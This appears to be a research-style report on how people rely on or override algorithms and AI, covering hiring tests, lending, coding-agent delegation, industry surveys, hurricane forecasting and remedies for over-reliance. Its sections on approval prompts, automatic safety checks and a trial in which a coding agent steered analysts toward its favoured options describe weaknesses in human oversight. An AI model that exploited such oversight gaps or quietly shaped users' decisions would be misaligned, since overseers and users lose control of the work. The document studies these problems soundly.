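A recruiter may overrule a test because an applicant has strengths it missed, or because the recruiter and applicant got on well. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, looked for evidence of both reasons in records from 15 companies that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. Applicants completed an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the ratings but were free to hire anyone.

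After companies introduced the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer. This saved money because companies paid for weeks of training, and half of the employees who left had done so within 99 days.

Hoffman and colleagues measured how often managers made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while turning down a green one. Suppose ten green and five yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The manager has chosen that yellow over eight greens, which counts as eight exceptions. The most the manager could have made is 30, by hiring three yellows over all ten greens, so the exception rate is 8 ÷ 30, or 27%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

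Among managers at the same location, those with an exception rate about ten percentage points higher hired employees who stayed about 6% less time. This suggests that managers were not making exceptions mainly because they had spotted hidden talent. Like most of the bail judges who overrode risk scores, they seem to have given too much weight to their own impressions.

The companies' records don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants whom managers hired after every green applicant had declined. But the pattern remained when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely.

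They also followed applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer than the yellow hired ahead of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence against hiring reds is therefore much stronger than the evidence against hiring yellows.

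Output records for 62,427 employees gave no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. The results do not show whether managers were prejudiced or just mistaken, and some individual exceptions may have been excellent choices. These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their errors. Recruiters for more complex jobs may have more useful knowledge to add.

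### Discretion in lending

Most of the evidence about lending concerns loan pricing rather than decisions to overrule a credit score. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* cites a 2015 study of car loans by Phillips and others, which estimated that salespeople increased profits by adjusting headquarters' price list. But Columbia Business School describes an analysis in which a company could have earned up to 27% more than it did with local discretion if headquarters had used the information behind its price list to set a separate price for each market.

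The 27% is a calculation rather than a trial result, but it shows why the value of an override depends on what it replaces. A salesperson who improves on a crude price list may have nothing to add to a detailed one. A bank that buys a better scoring system can't assume that its loan officers' overrides will remain as useful.

The same distinction between knowledge and habit should apply when loan officers overrule credit scores. Suppose an applicant's income fell last year because of parental leave, and this lowered their score. An officer who has seen a letter confirming the applicant's return to work has a specific reason to approve the loan. An officer who approves it because the applicant seems dependable is relying on an impression, as the hiring managers may have done.

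A bank can check only some of its loan officers' overrides. It learns whether applicants approved against the score's recommendation repay their loans, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Courts have the same problem with defendants they detain, since they can't observe what those defendants would have done if released. An officer who habitually turns away good customers will have few bad loans on record and may look like an excellent judge of risk.

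## How much do software developers and office workers delegate to AI agents?

Software developers let AI agents make most decisions about how to do a task, but still make most decisions about what the task is. They also let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. The evidence about office workers is more limited, and much of it concerns what they believe about AI rather than what they let it do.

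Anyone who uses an agent has to decide when to check its work. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop's payment page. The developer can approve each action in advance, which could prevent a harmful one but means constant interruptions. They can let the agent run and stop it if something looks wrong, which works only if they are watching. Or they can review the finished code, which takes the least attention but comes too late if the agent has already deleted customer records.

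Approving every action a coding agent takes soon becomes tedious. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and each led to around ten actions. At 15 seconds per action, a developer would spend about ten minutes per session on approvals.

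### How delegation changes with experience

An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), used two sets of records to examine how people make this choice. The first covered whole Claude Code sessions, so the researchers could see how long the agent worked and when people stopped it. The second was a random sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. It covered many more kinds of work, but the researchers couldn't link the actions into sessions. For privacy reasons, an AI model classified the records and the researchers did not read them.

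Claude Code at the time asked permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

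Most of these stretches were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, and only the very longest grew much. The length that one in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed.

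The agent also limited its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. These questions make the developer's job safer only if the agent also asks before risky actions, such as deleting a database, and not just about minor choices, such as a button's colour. The study did not establish whether the agent asked at the right moments.

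Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in the customer sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. That probably overstates software's share of all agents, because programming involves many small, repeated actions. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the records sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

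### Active monitoring or less checking?

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. But they may simply have stopped checking much of its work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening.

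The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of active monitoring. A new user who dislikes what the agent is about to do can refuse permission, while a user with automatic approval has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Users also interrupted for reasons other than correcting the agent. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, but 17% occurred because the agent was slow or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupted for the same mix of reasons, they supplied information or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

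The experienced users may also have been unusually keen to delegate from the start. The study's comparison included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five or more a day. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

To settle the question, researchers would need to know what share of an agent's mistakes people catch before the mistakes do harm, and how that share changes as the same people gain experience. They could plant harmless errors in real sessions and record whether users stopped the agent, found the error in the finished work or missed it. If people caught as many errors with automatic approval as they had when approving each step, Anthropic's explanation would look right.

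### What approval prompts catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, an over-reliance rate of 86% by the definition used earlier.

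Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Even so, the drop is what we would expect if people approve requests out of habit.

These results suggest a third explanation for the February findings. New users may approve each action without really checking it. If so, experienced users lose little protection when they turn off approval requests. That would make automatic approval less alarming, but it would not show that experienced users are watching the agent closely.

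Many users have let the agent act without asking permission. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched the checks off or told the agent not to ask again before running system commands. Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent submitted for approval. A developer who reads a plan can object to it and redirect the agent before it has taken many actions.

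Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its product. Since August, new sessions on many of its subscriptions have started in a mode where an automatic check allows routine actions and blocks those that look dangerous. In the experiment, this check blocked 89% of the commands that replaced ordinary requests. The software developer Willison accepts that the check is better than constant approval requests, because "confirmation fatigue is real", but notes that it still misses 11%.

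Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Much of that increase probably reflects the new default rather than growth in users' trust. The change in default also makes the February figures hard to update, since a user who keeps the default now delegates far more than a similar user did a year ago.

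### Who makes the decisions?

How often people approve an agent's actions shows little about who directs the work. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, published in June, is the closest follow-up to the February research. It used a model to identify the meaningful decisions in each session and classify them by who made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The study did not update the February figures on approvals and interruptions.

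People who knew more about the task delegated more with each instruction. An expert's instruction set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's. Novices' sessions succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people of intermediate skill or above. This suggests that heavy delegation can be sensible when the person knows what to ask for. However, the same kind of model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, and it may have rated users as more expert when their sessions went smoothly.

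The 70% may also overstate how much people shape the work, because someone can formally make a decision but go with the option the agent favours. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this with 50 professional analysts. Each used a coding agent to study data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend an advice service to every farm or end it. Along the way, the analysts made four choices, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, the researchers randomly picked which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

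The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent also favoured one side on the final recommendation, but this had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Its preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

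Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had given them, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

None of this was over-reliance, because both options were defensible. The participants may have gained a lot from the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. The danger is greater for an employer who wants several independent opinions. If five analysts use the same agent, their agreement may reflect only the agent's tendency to favor one option.

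### What employers allow

People appear more cautious about delegating to agents in surveys than in Claude Code's records. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The share using agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in a year, and daily use from 14% to 37%. Yet 63% said they rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention.

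This is compatible with a quarter of Claude Code sessions starting without permission checks, because a developer can turn the checks off and still intervene by reading the finished code and asking for changes. The survey also covered people who use other agents, or who use agents only occasionally.

Some of the caution comes from employers rather than developers. In the same survey, 60% said that agents are blocked from making system changes without approval. A developer may be willing to let an agent update a live website but work for an employer that forbids it, and such rules differ between industries. However, 82% had concerns about the accuracy of agents' information, so many developers might keep some limits even if their employers dropped them.

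The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much developers delegate. Respondents to a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google announced in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, but its engineers still had to approve that code.

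Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Agents therefore made at most about 12% of changes without that kind of help. The figure does not measure how closely anyone read the other 88%.

### Can developers tell whether delegation saves time?

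Developers who delegate to save time may misjudge how much they save. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed.

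The slowdown is out of date because those programmers used much weaker tools than today's agents. In a second experiment that METR began later that year, programmers who had taken part in the first took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though either result could have been due to chance. METR considered the estimates unreliable because some programmers refused to take part, or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped a lot with those tasks, so the true saving may have been larger.

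The programmers' misjudgement matters more than the slowdown. They had just finished the work and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A team that wants to know whether an agent saves time should therefore measure how long some tasks take with and without it, including checking and repairs.

### Whom office workers trust

In August 2026, the research and media company Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who used AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of the executives surveyed trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of employees who managed nobody.

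Two thirds of executives did not say they felt this way, though the headline could give the impression that most did. The survey's co-authors wrote that executives offload their thinking to AI "more than anyone", but the figure for managers below executive level was slightly higher, at 34.8%. The survey did not measure whether executives follow AI's advice when they make important decisions.

It also does not show that executives over-trust AI. Some of them may be right that it has better judgment than they do, at least on certain questions. Brian Elliott, a co-author, suggests that the two groups might differ because AI is good at producing a summary for an executive but less good at solving the specific problem that an individual contributor faces that day. If so, both groups could be judging it fairly on the work they see it do.

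Individual contributors also have more to lose by praising AI. Charter's researchers interviewed another 91 workers and found that the better people became with AI, the more they realised how much could be done without them. Elliott thinks executives are mostly free of this worry. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the consulting firm BCG, 61% of respondents believed agents could do half their job within three years.

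A worker who fears replacement might avoid delegating tasks that an agent could do well, or delegate them secretly. An employer who relied on a survey could mistake the first for distrust and the second for low use. Records of which tasks people give to agents would be more informative, but workers worried about their jobs have good reason to object to their employer collecting them.

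## Why does acceptance differ between industries?

Acceptance differs partly because industries give people different tasks. People seem more willing to use a system when they can check its output, see how its earlier advice turned out and reverse a bad decision. But few studies compare industries directly, and most that do are surveys. Their results depend on whether the respondents are members of the public, employees or firms.

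### What the public, employees and firms report

In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,287 American adults about their trust in AI in various sectors. Finance did worst, with 19% trusting AI and 48% distrusting it. In health, 23% trusted it and 46% distrusted it. Leisure and entertainment did best, with 31% on each side. In YouGov's British survey, 15% trusted AI in finance and 53% distrusted it, while technology had the smallest gap, with 28% trusting AI and 38% distrusting it. YouGov gives the same sample size for both countries, which may be a copying error.

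A question about "AI in finance" leaves people to imagine what the AI does. Someone picturing a program that refuses loans might answer differently if asked about one that spots stolen cards.

Finance ranks last among industries for acceptance of AI by the American public, but its own employees are among the most trusting. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They counted employees as trusting AI if they were at least somewhat willing to rely on its output, or share data with it, for work. In finance and information technology, 62–67% of employees trusted AI, compared with 46–48% in healthcare and in arts and entertainment. The public and the employees may both be sensible, because a customer can't ignore a refused loan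 the way a bank employee can ignore a bad summary.

Across all industries, 66% of employees who used AI had relied on its output at work without evaluating it, 24% only rarely and 42% at least sometimes. Much of the unchecked output was presumably right, so the 66% is not a rate of over-reliance.

Industries did not differ in "complacent or inappropriate" use once the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. The adjustment matters because frequent users have more chances to skip a check. If everyone skipped the check one time in 20, someone who used AI ten times a year would have a 40% chance of skipping it at least once, and a daily user would almost certainly do so. However, the category also covers behaviour such as uploading company data to public tools, so industries could still differ in how often people skip checks.

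Firms are more cautious about letting AI act than about taking its advice. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports a May survey of 60 technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited AI agents to looking things up. Another 5% of retailers let agents act with human approval, and 15% of construction firms gave them no access. If the 60 executives were split evenly between the three industries, that 5% is one company, so the differences between industries mean very little. No company in any of the three industries let agents act fully on their own, which is more informative than the differences.

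Workers' desire for automation also differs from their trust in it and from what their employers allow. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 computer-based tasks from their own occupations. Workers rated how much they would want to hand a task over to an AI system that could do all of it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks overall, but for only 17.1% in arts, design and media. Because the question assumed that the AI was capable, doubt about its accuracy doesn't fully explain the low ratings.

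### Testing the explanations

**Ease of checking** is a plausible explanation for high acceptance in software development, where developers can often run tests on an agent's code and delegate a great deal. When Shao and colleagues had 52 AI experts rate how much human involvement each task needed, jobs with routine tasks and easily verified results tended to get lower ratings. But people don't always check when they can. The lawyers who filed invented cases could have looked them up in minutes. Easy checking may therefore encourage people to delegate without reducing the number of errors they let through.

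Seeing errors quickly should also help, since a judge who never discovers that a detention was unnecessary can't learn from it. Yet Zara's managers could see their revenue and still cut prices more than the system recommended. They couldn't see what the recommended prices would have earned.

People are warier of AI when they may not be able to undo what it does. In YouGov's American survey, 31% trusted AI at least somewhat to provide information or recommendations. In a separate survey four days later, 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions. The firms in the PYMNTS survey made the same distinction. A company can discard a wrong answer more easily than recover a wrong payment, but it may also restrict agents for security reasons. Collision avoidance in aviation is an exception. Crews must obey the system even though they can't undo a wrong manoeuvre, because waiting could be just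 as irreversible.

The evidence on **liability** comes from within professions and is mixed, since fear of blame can push people towards a system or away from it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) provides better evidence that being observed matters. In a field experiment, 450 remote workers sorted images with the help of AI recommendations, hoping that a good report from an evaluator would extend their contracts. They followed the recommendations less, and performed worse, when the evaluator could see how much they relied on AI. Their concern was reputation rather than legal liability, but they all did the same task, so the kind of work can't explain the difference.

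**Professional discretion** varies between industries. Bail judges may override a score for any reason, but pilots must normally follow a collision warning, so a high acceptance rate among pilots is weak evidence that they trust the warnings. Workers in the arts want to keep control of work they value. One told Shao and colleagues that AI should make their workflow less tedious, but added "No content creation". Across all tasks, workers were somewhat less keen to automate the ones they enjoyed.

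People who think **each case is unique** may resist a system that treats cases alike. The earlier finding that people prefer humans where personal treatment seems to matter supports this, at least for patients and customers. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey of 2,357 American adults by Friis and Riley. Participants supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI, and 58% when they imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. They still rejected it for clergy, childcare workers and therapists. They considered using AI in these jobs wrong in itself, which is a different objection from believing that it would miss what is unique about a case.

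**Threats to jobs** seem to matter for individual tasks. Workers in Shao's study were less keen to automate tasks when they worried about losing their jobs, but the correlation was only −0.22, so the worry accounts for about 5% of the variation. Between industries, the pattern is reversed. In Gillespie's survey, employees in finance and information technology reported both the greatest effects of AI on jobs and the most trust. One reason may be that AI threatens jobs where it works well. *What is Work For?* (2026) finds that people feel most threatened in the occupations where early evidence suggests automation might occur.

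Surveys of open resistance are even harder to interpret. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) cites a survey of 2,400 office workers and executives in which 29% of employees admitted sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The AI company Writer helped commission the survey, which counted using unapproved AI tools as sabotage, even though this may be a sign of enthusiasm for AI.

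The table applies the seven explanations to one or two tasks from each industry. "E" marks a cell based on a study, a rule or a record. The other cells are inferences from how people do the work.

| Task | Can people check the output? | Do errors show soon? | Can people undo the decision? | Who answers for errors? | How much discretion? | Do cases seem unique? | Are jobs threatened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
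| Reading medical scans | Partly, from the same image (E) | Often not for months | Sometimes | Doctor and hospital | High | Yes | Possibly |
| Setting bail | Hardly | Never, for needless detention (E) | Partly | Judge | High (E) | Yes | Little |
| Legal research | Yes, for invented cases (E) | Only if someone looks (E) | Partly | Lawyer (E) | High | Partly | Possibly |
| Avoiding mid-air collisions | No (E) | Within a minute (E) | No (E) | Disputed (E) | Almost none (E) | No | Little |
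| Pricing clearance stock | Hardly | Sales do, lost revenue doesn't | Yes, for later sales | Manager, through bonuses (E) | High (E) | Partly | Possibly |
| Hiring service staff | Hardly | Only for people hired (E) | At a cost | Manager, weakly | High (E) | Yes | Possibly |
| Writing code | Often, with tests (E) | In minutes or months | Usually | Developer and employer | Depends on employer (E) | Rarely | Many expect so (E) |
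| Forecasting hurricanes | Yes, against other models and live data (E) | Within five days (E) | Forecast yes, evacuation no | Forecasting agency | High (E) | Partly (E) | Little |

Even a marked cell shows only that a condition holds, not that the condition makes people accept or reject advice. The columns on unique cases and threatened jobs are based almost entirely on inference.

### Why hurricane forecasters took up AI quickly

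Hurricane forecasting meets several conditions that should favour good use of AI. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours during a storm, predicting its position and strength up to five days ahead. Forecasters can therefore see how each forecast turned out within five days, although official scoring comes after the season.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, explain how the center does this. They measure how far the storm was from its predicted position, then compare that error with the error of a simple baseline model, which uses past storms and the current storm's motion but no information about the atmosphere:

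skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

In the Atlantic in 2025, the center's two-day forecasts missed by 53 nautical miles on average. Their skill was 72%, meaning that their average error was 72% smaller than the baseline's, which must therefore have been about 190 nautical miles.

The center began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025. That season, Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the official Atlantic forecasts of storms' paths up to three days ahead, and beat the eastern Pacific ones from two to five days ahead. In 2026 the center added the model to some of the combined forecasts its specialists consult, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

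Forecasters accepted the model without being able to explain its predictions. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said this "makes us a little uncomfortable" (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The model's good record seems to have outweighed the discomfort. Separate scores for a storm's path and strength also help forecasters trust a model for one and not the other, which Lee and See would call functional specificity. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the European forecasting centre's AI model predicted paths well in 2025 but predicted strength worse than a simple baseline did.

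Forecasters can score both the advice they followed and the advice they rejected, because a hurricane takes the same path whichever forecast the center issues. This advantage may matter more than speed. A bank can't observe whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid, and Zara couldn't observe how much it would have sold at a price it never charged.

But quick scoring may not be the main reason the National Hurricane Center adopted the model quickly. Google's engineers worked closely with the center's scientists to build it, according to Michigan Public (2025). The center's science officer says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the center also tested AI models before using them in operations and has decades of experience in combining new tools with old ones. Specialists did not have to give up any authority to add one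 more model to those they already used.

Forecasters took up DeepMind's model quickly, but they may not yet give it the right weight. Up to 6 September 2026, its five-day forecasts of storms' paths beat the official ones by as much as 30%. On accuracy alone, the specialists seem to rely on it too little. However, Lowry notes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials planning an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't swing every six hours. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell were the most accurate, but at first they jumped around far more than the official ones.

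The center could find out how much this steadiness reduces accuracy by smoothing the model's past forecasts until they were as steady as its own. If the smoothed forecasts were still more accurate than the center's, its specialists would have good reason to rely more on the model.

### Do tasks explain more than industries?

Industries can't yet be ranked by over-trust, because studies in different industries use different systems, tasks and measures. Clinicians override a median of 87% of drug interaction warnings, while Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission requests. This difference doesn't show that clinicians are more sceptical than developers, because acceptance rates could be far apart even if both groups judged every case perfectly. If 92% of warnings were clinically insignificant, as at one medical centre, and 99% of commands were safe, clinicians there would correctly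 override 92% of the warnings and developers would correctly approve 99% of the commands.

Even when a survey asks everyone the same questions, differences between industries may partly reflect where respondents live. In Gillespie's survey, the share of employees who trust AI at work ranged from 31% in Japan to 81% in India and Nigeria, a much wider gap than the one between industries. The researchers did not recruit a representative sample of each industry, so an industry's score could be higher just because more of its respondents lived in India. They advise treating the industry figures as broad trends.

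Differences within industries are a better reason to look at tasks. In law, most of the bail judges rejected too much good advice, while lawyers cited invented cases in court filings. Doctors overrode genetic warnings about painkillers far more often when the patient had taken a similar drug before. The AI experts in Shao's study judged that agents could handle most of a computer programmer's tasks alone, but that most of an IT project manager's tasks needed considerable human input. Those ratings date from early 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now, but they still show a contrast between two jobs in one sector.

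Industry still matters because it determines many of the rules people work under, including whether they may override a system. Industries also differ in which tasks workers want to keep for themselves, as the low figure for arts, design and media suggests.

Researchers could begin to separate the two influences by using ratings like Shao's to compare the variation between sectors with the variation between tasks in the same sector. Those ratings cover only what workers want, so to compare over-reliance and under-reliance, researchers would need to give people from several industries the same task and the same system, with the same share of wrong answers, and count how often they accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. If nurses, lawyers and programmers made similar mistakes, the differences between their workplaces would probably come from the tasks and rules rather than from the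 people.

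## What helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice?

The most useful remedies show people which outputs to doubt or make outputs quicker to check. Many others only change how willing people are to follow a system, so people accept less bad advice but reject more good advice, or the reverse. In the most promising trial so far, doctors reasoned better when each of a chatbot's recommendations came with a coloured signal. But the researchers had planted the chatbot's errors, and the signal may be worse at catching errors a chatbot makes by itself.

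### How to judge a remedy

A remedy should reduce over-reliance or under-reliance without raising the other by as much. A warning can fail to do this if it makes people less trusting but no better at spotting errors. The insurance reviewer described earlier accepted 70 of a program's 100 wrong answers and rejected 90 of its 900 right ones. If a warning made this reviewer randomly reject a tenth of the answers they would otherwise have accepted, they would catch seven more errors but reject 81 more right answers. Over-reliance would fall from 70% to 63%, while under-reliance would rise from 10% to 19%.

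Now suppose the program flags handwritten claims, which it often misreads. The reviewer checks those more carefully, catches 21 more errors and rejects only nine more correct answers. Over-reliance falls by 21 percentage points and under-reliance rises by one, so this remedy passes the test.

The program gives far more right answers than wrong ones, so a remedy can pass the test and still lower accuracy. That would happen here if over-reliance fell by ten points and under-reliance rose by five. A remedy that fails the test can still be useful if it stops someone from overriding an excellent program.

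### Explanations

Researchers have studied explanations more than any other remedy, with disappointing results. Explanations are meant to help people notice when the reasons for an output are bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations brought no further gain.

Romeo and Conti (2025, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. The review included only studies of automation bias or over-reliance, so it provides little evidence on whether explanations help people who reject good advice.

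Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, measured both errors. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from a recruitment website to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. An AI that was right 80% of the time gave its answer, sometimes with written reasons. The averages for the two groups combined were roughly as follows:

| | AI's answer alone | AI's answer with written reasons |
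|---|---|---|
| **Over-reliance** | 71% | 77% |
| **Under-reliance** | 17% | 14% |
| **Accuracy** | 72% | 74% |
| **Seconds per task** | 6 | 11 |

The reasons made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Over-reliance rose by more than under-reliance fell, so the reasons fail the test. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because the AI was right four times out of five, and that gain could easily be due to chance. Highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's reply had no clear effect on over-reliance or under-reliance, and it also took longer.

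The over-reliance figures overstate how often the AI misled people, because participants got about 53% of similar questions wrong without any AI. Even so, people given written reasons were more likely to go along with a wrong answer.

Results are similar for explanations of images. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's output. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of research on these maps, found that the AI's accuracy greatly affected the results, but features of the explanation had surprisingly little effect.

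*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions, but only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, an insurance program might show that a claim's invoice number also appears on another customer's claim, which a reviewer can confirm in seconds. If the explanation is only that the claim "resembles known fraud", the reviewer has a reason to be suspicious but nothing to look up.

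Contradictions within an explanation can also help people notice and reject bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment in which such inconsistencies reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. A fluent, consistent explanation of a wrong answer would not give readers this clue.

### Warnings and training

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants sorted images of fictitious tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. For the first 60 samples, an AI's suggested answer appeared above the image. The suggestion was wrong for ten samples, all with the same 60/40 mix of colours. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI, so that the researchers could see whether they had picked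 up its bias.

In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives approximate error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
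|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| **1** | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| **1** | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| **2** | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| **2** | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| **3** | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| **3** | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| **3** | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment, but the same warning made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still protected people after the AI was turned off, because the warned group then did about as well as people who had never had the AI. But the difference in errors between the warned and unwarned groups, 15% against 24%, could also be due to chance.

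They also recommend emphasising the risk of error rather than accuracy. The evidence for this is thin because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ reliably. Only the "20% wrong" group did reliably better than people with no information, and only in the second half of the samples with the AI.

The warnings did not make people reject good advice, but this task could hardly have shown such an effect, because participants who doubted the AI could still see the right answer for themselves. A radiologist who became equally doubtful about a program that finds tumours people miss might dismiss tumours it had correctly identified.

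Knowing how often a system errs is also not enough for people to reject its bad advice. In the first experiment, the people with no information estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% when it was 17%, yet they followed its wrong advice most often. To reject that advice, they needed to know that the AI was wrong about one particular kind of sample.

Specific warnings may work better than general ones. Ventura and colleagues tested five introductions to their skin cancer program, with various examples of confident and unconfident predictions. Only one reliably affected how well people's ratings of individual predictions matched the program's performance. It showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same mole could greatly change the prediction. People's ratings did not become more accurate after they had rated 15 predictions, probably because they never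 learned which predictions were right. Since the experiment measured only ratings, it doesn't show whether people would have rejected more of the wrong predictions.

Training is more thorough than a warning, but the evidence that it works is weak. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong directives after lessons about automation bias, but they missed just as many events, and 20 hours of AI training did not stop doctors in Pakistan from following bad advice. Practice might work better than lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through an exercise with a chatbot. A good trial would give students both right and wrong advice and count how much of each they accepted.

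### A traffic light for doctors

Some systems display a confidence level for each output as a number, a phrase or a colour. This helps only if confidence is lower when the output is wrong and people know how to use it. Agarwal and colleagues studied radiologists who saw the AI's probability for each disease, and found that middling probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates in the wrong direction. Ventura and colleagues cite experiments in which people's reliance depended more on how accurate a system had seemed in use than on its stated accuracy or confidence.

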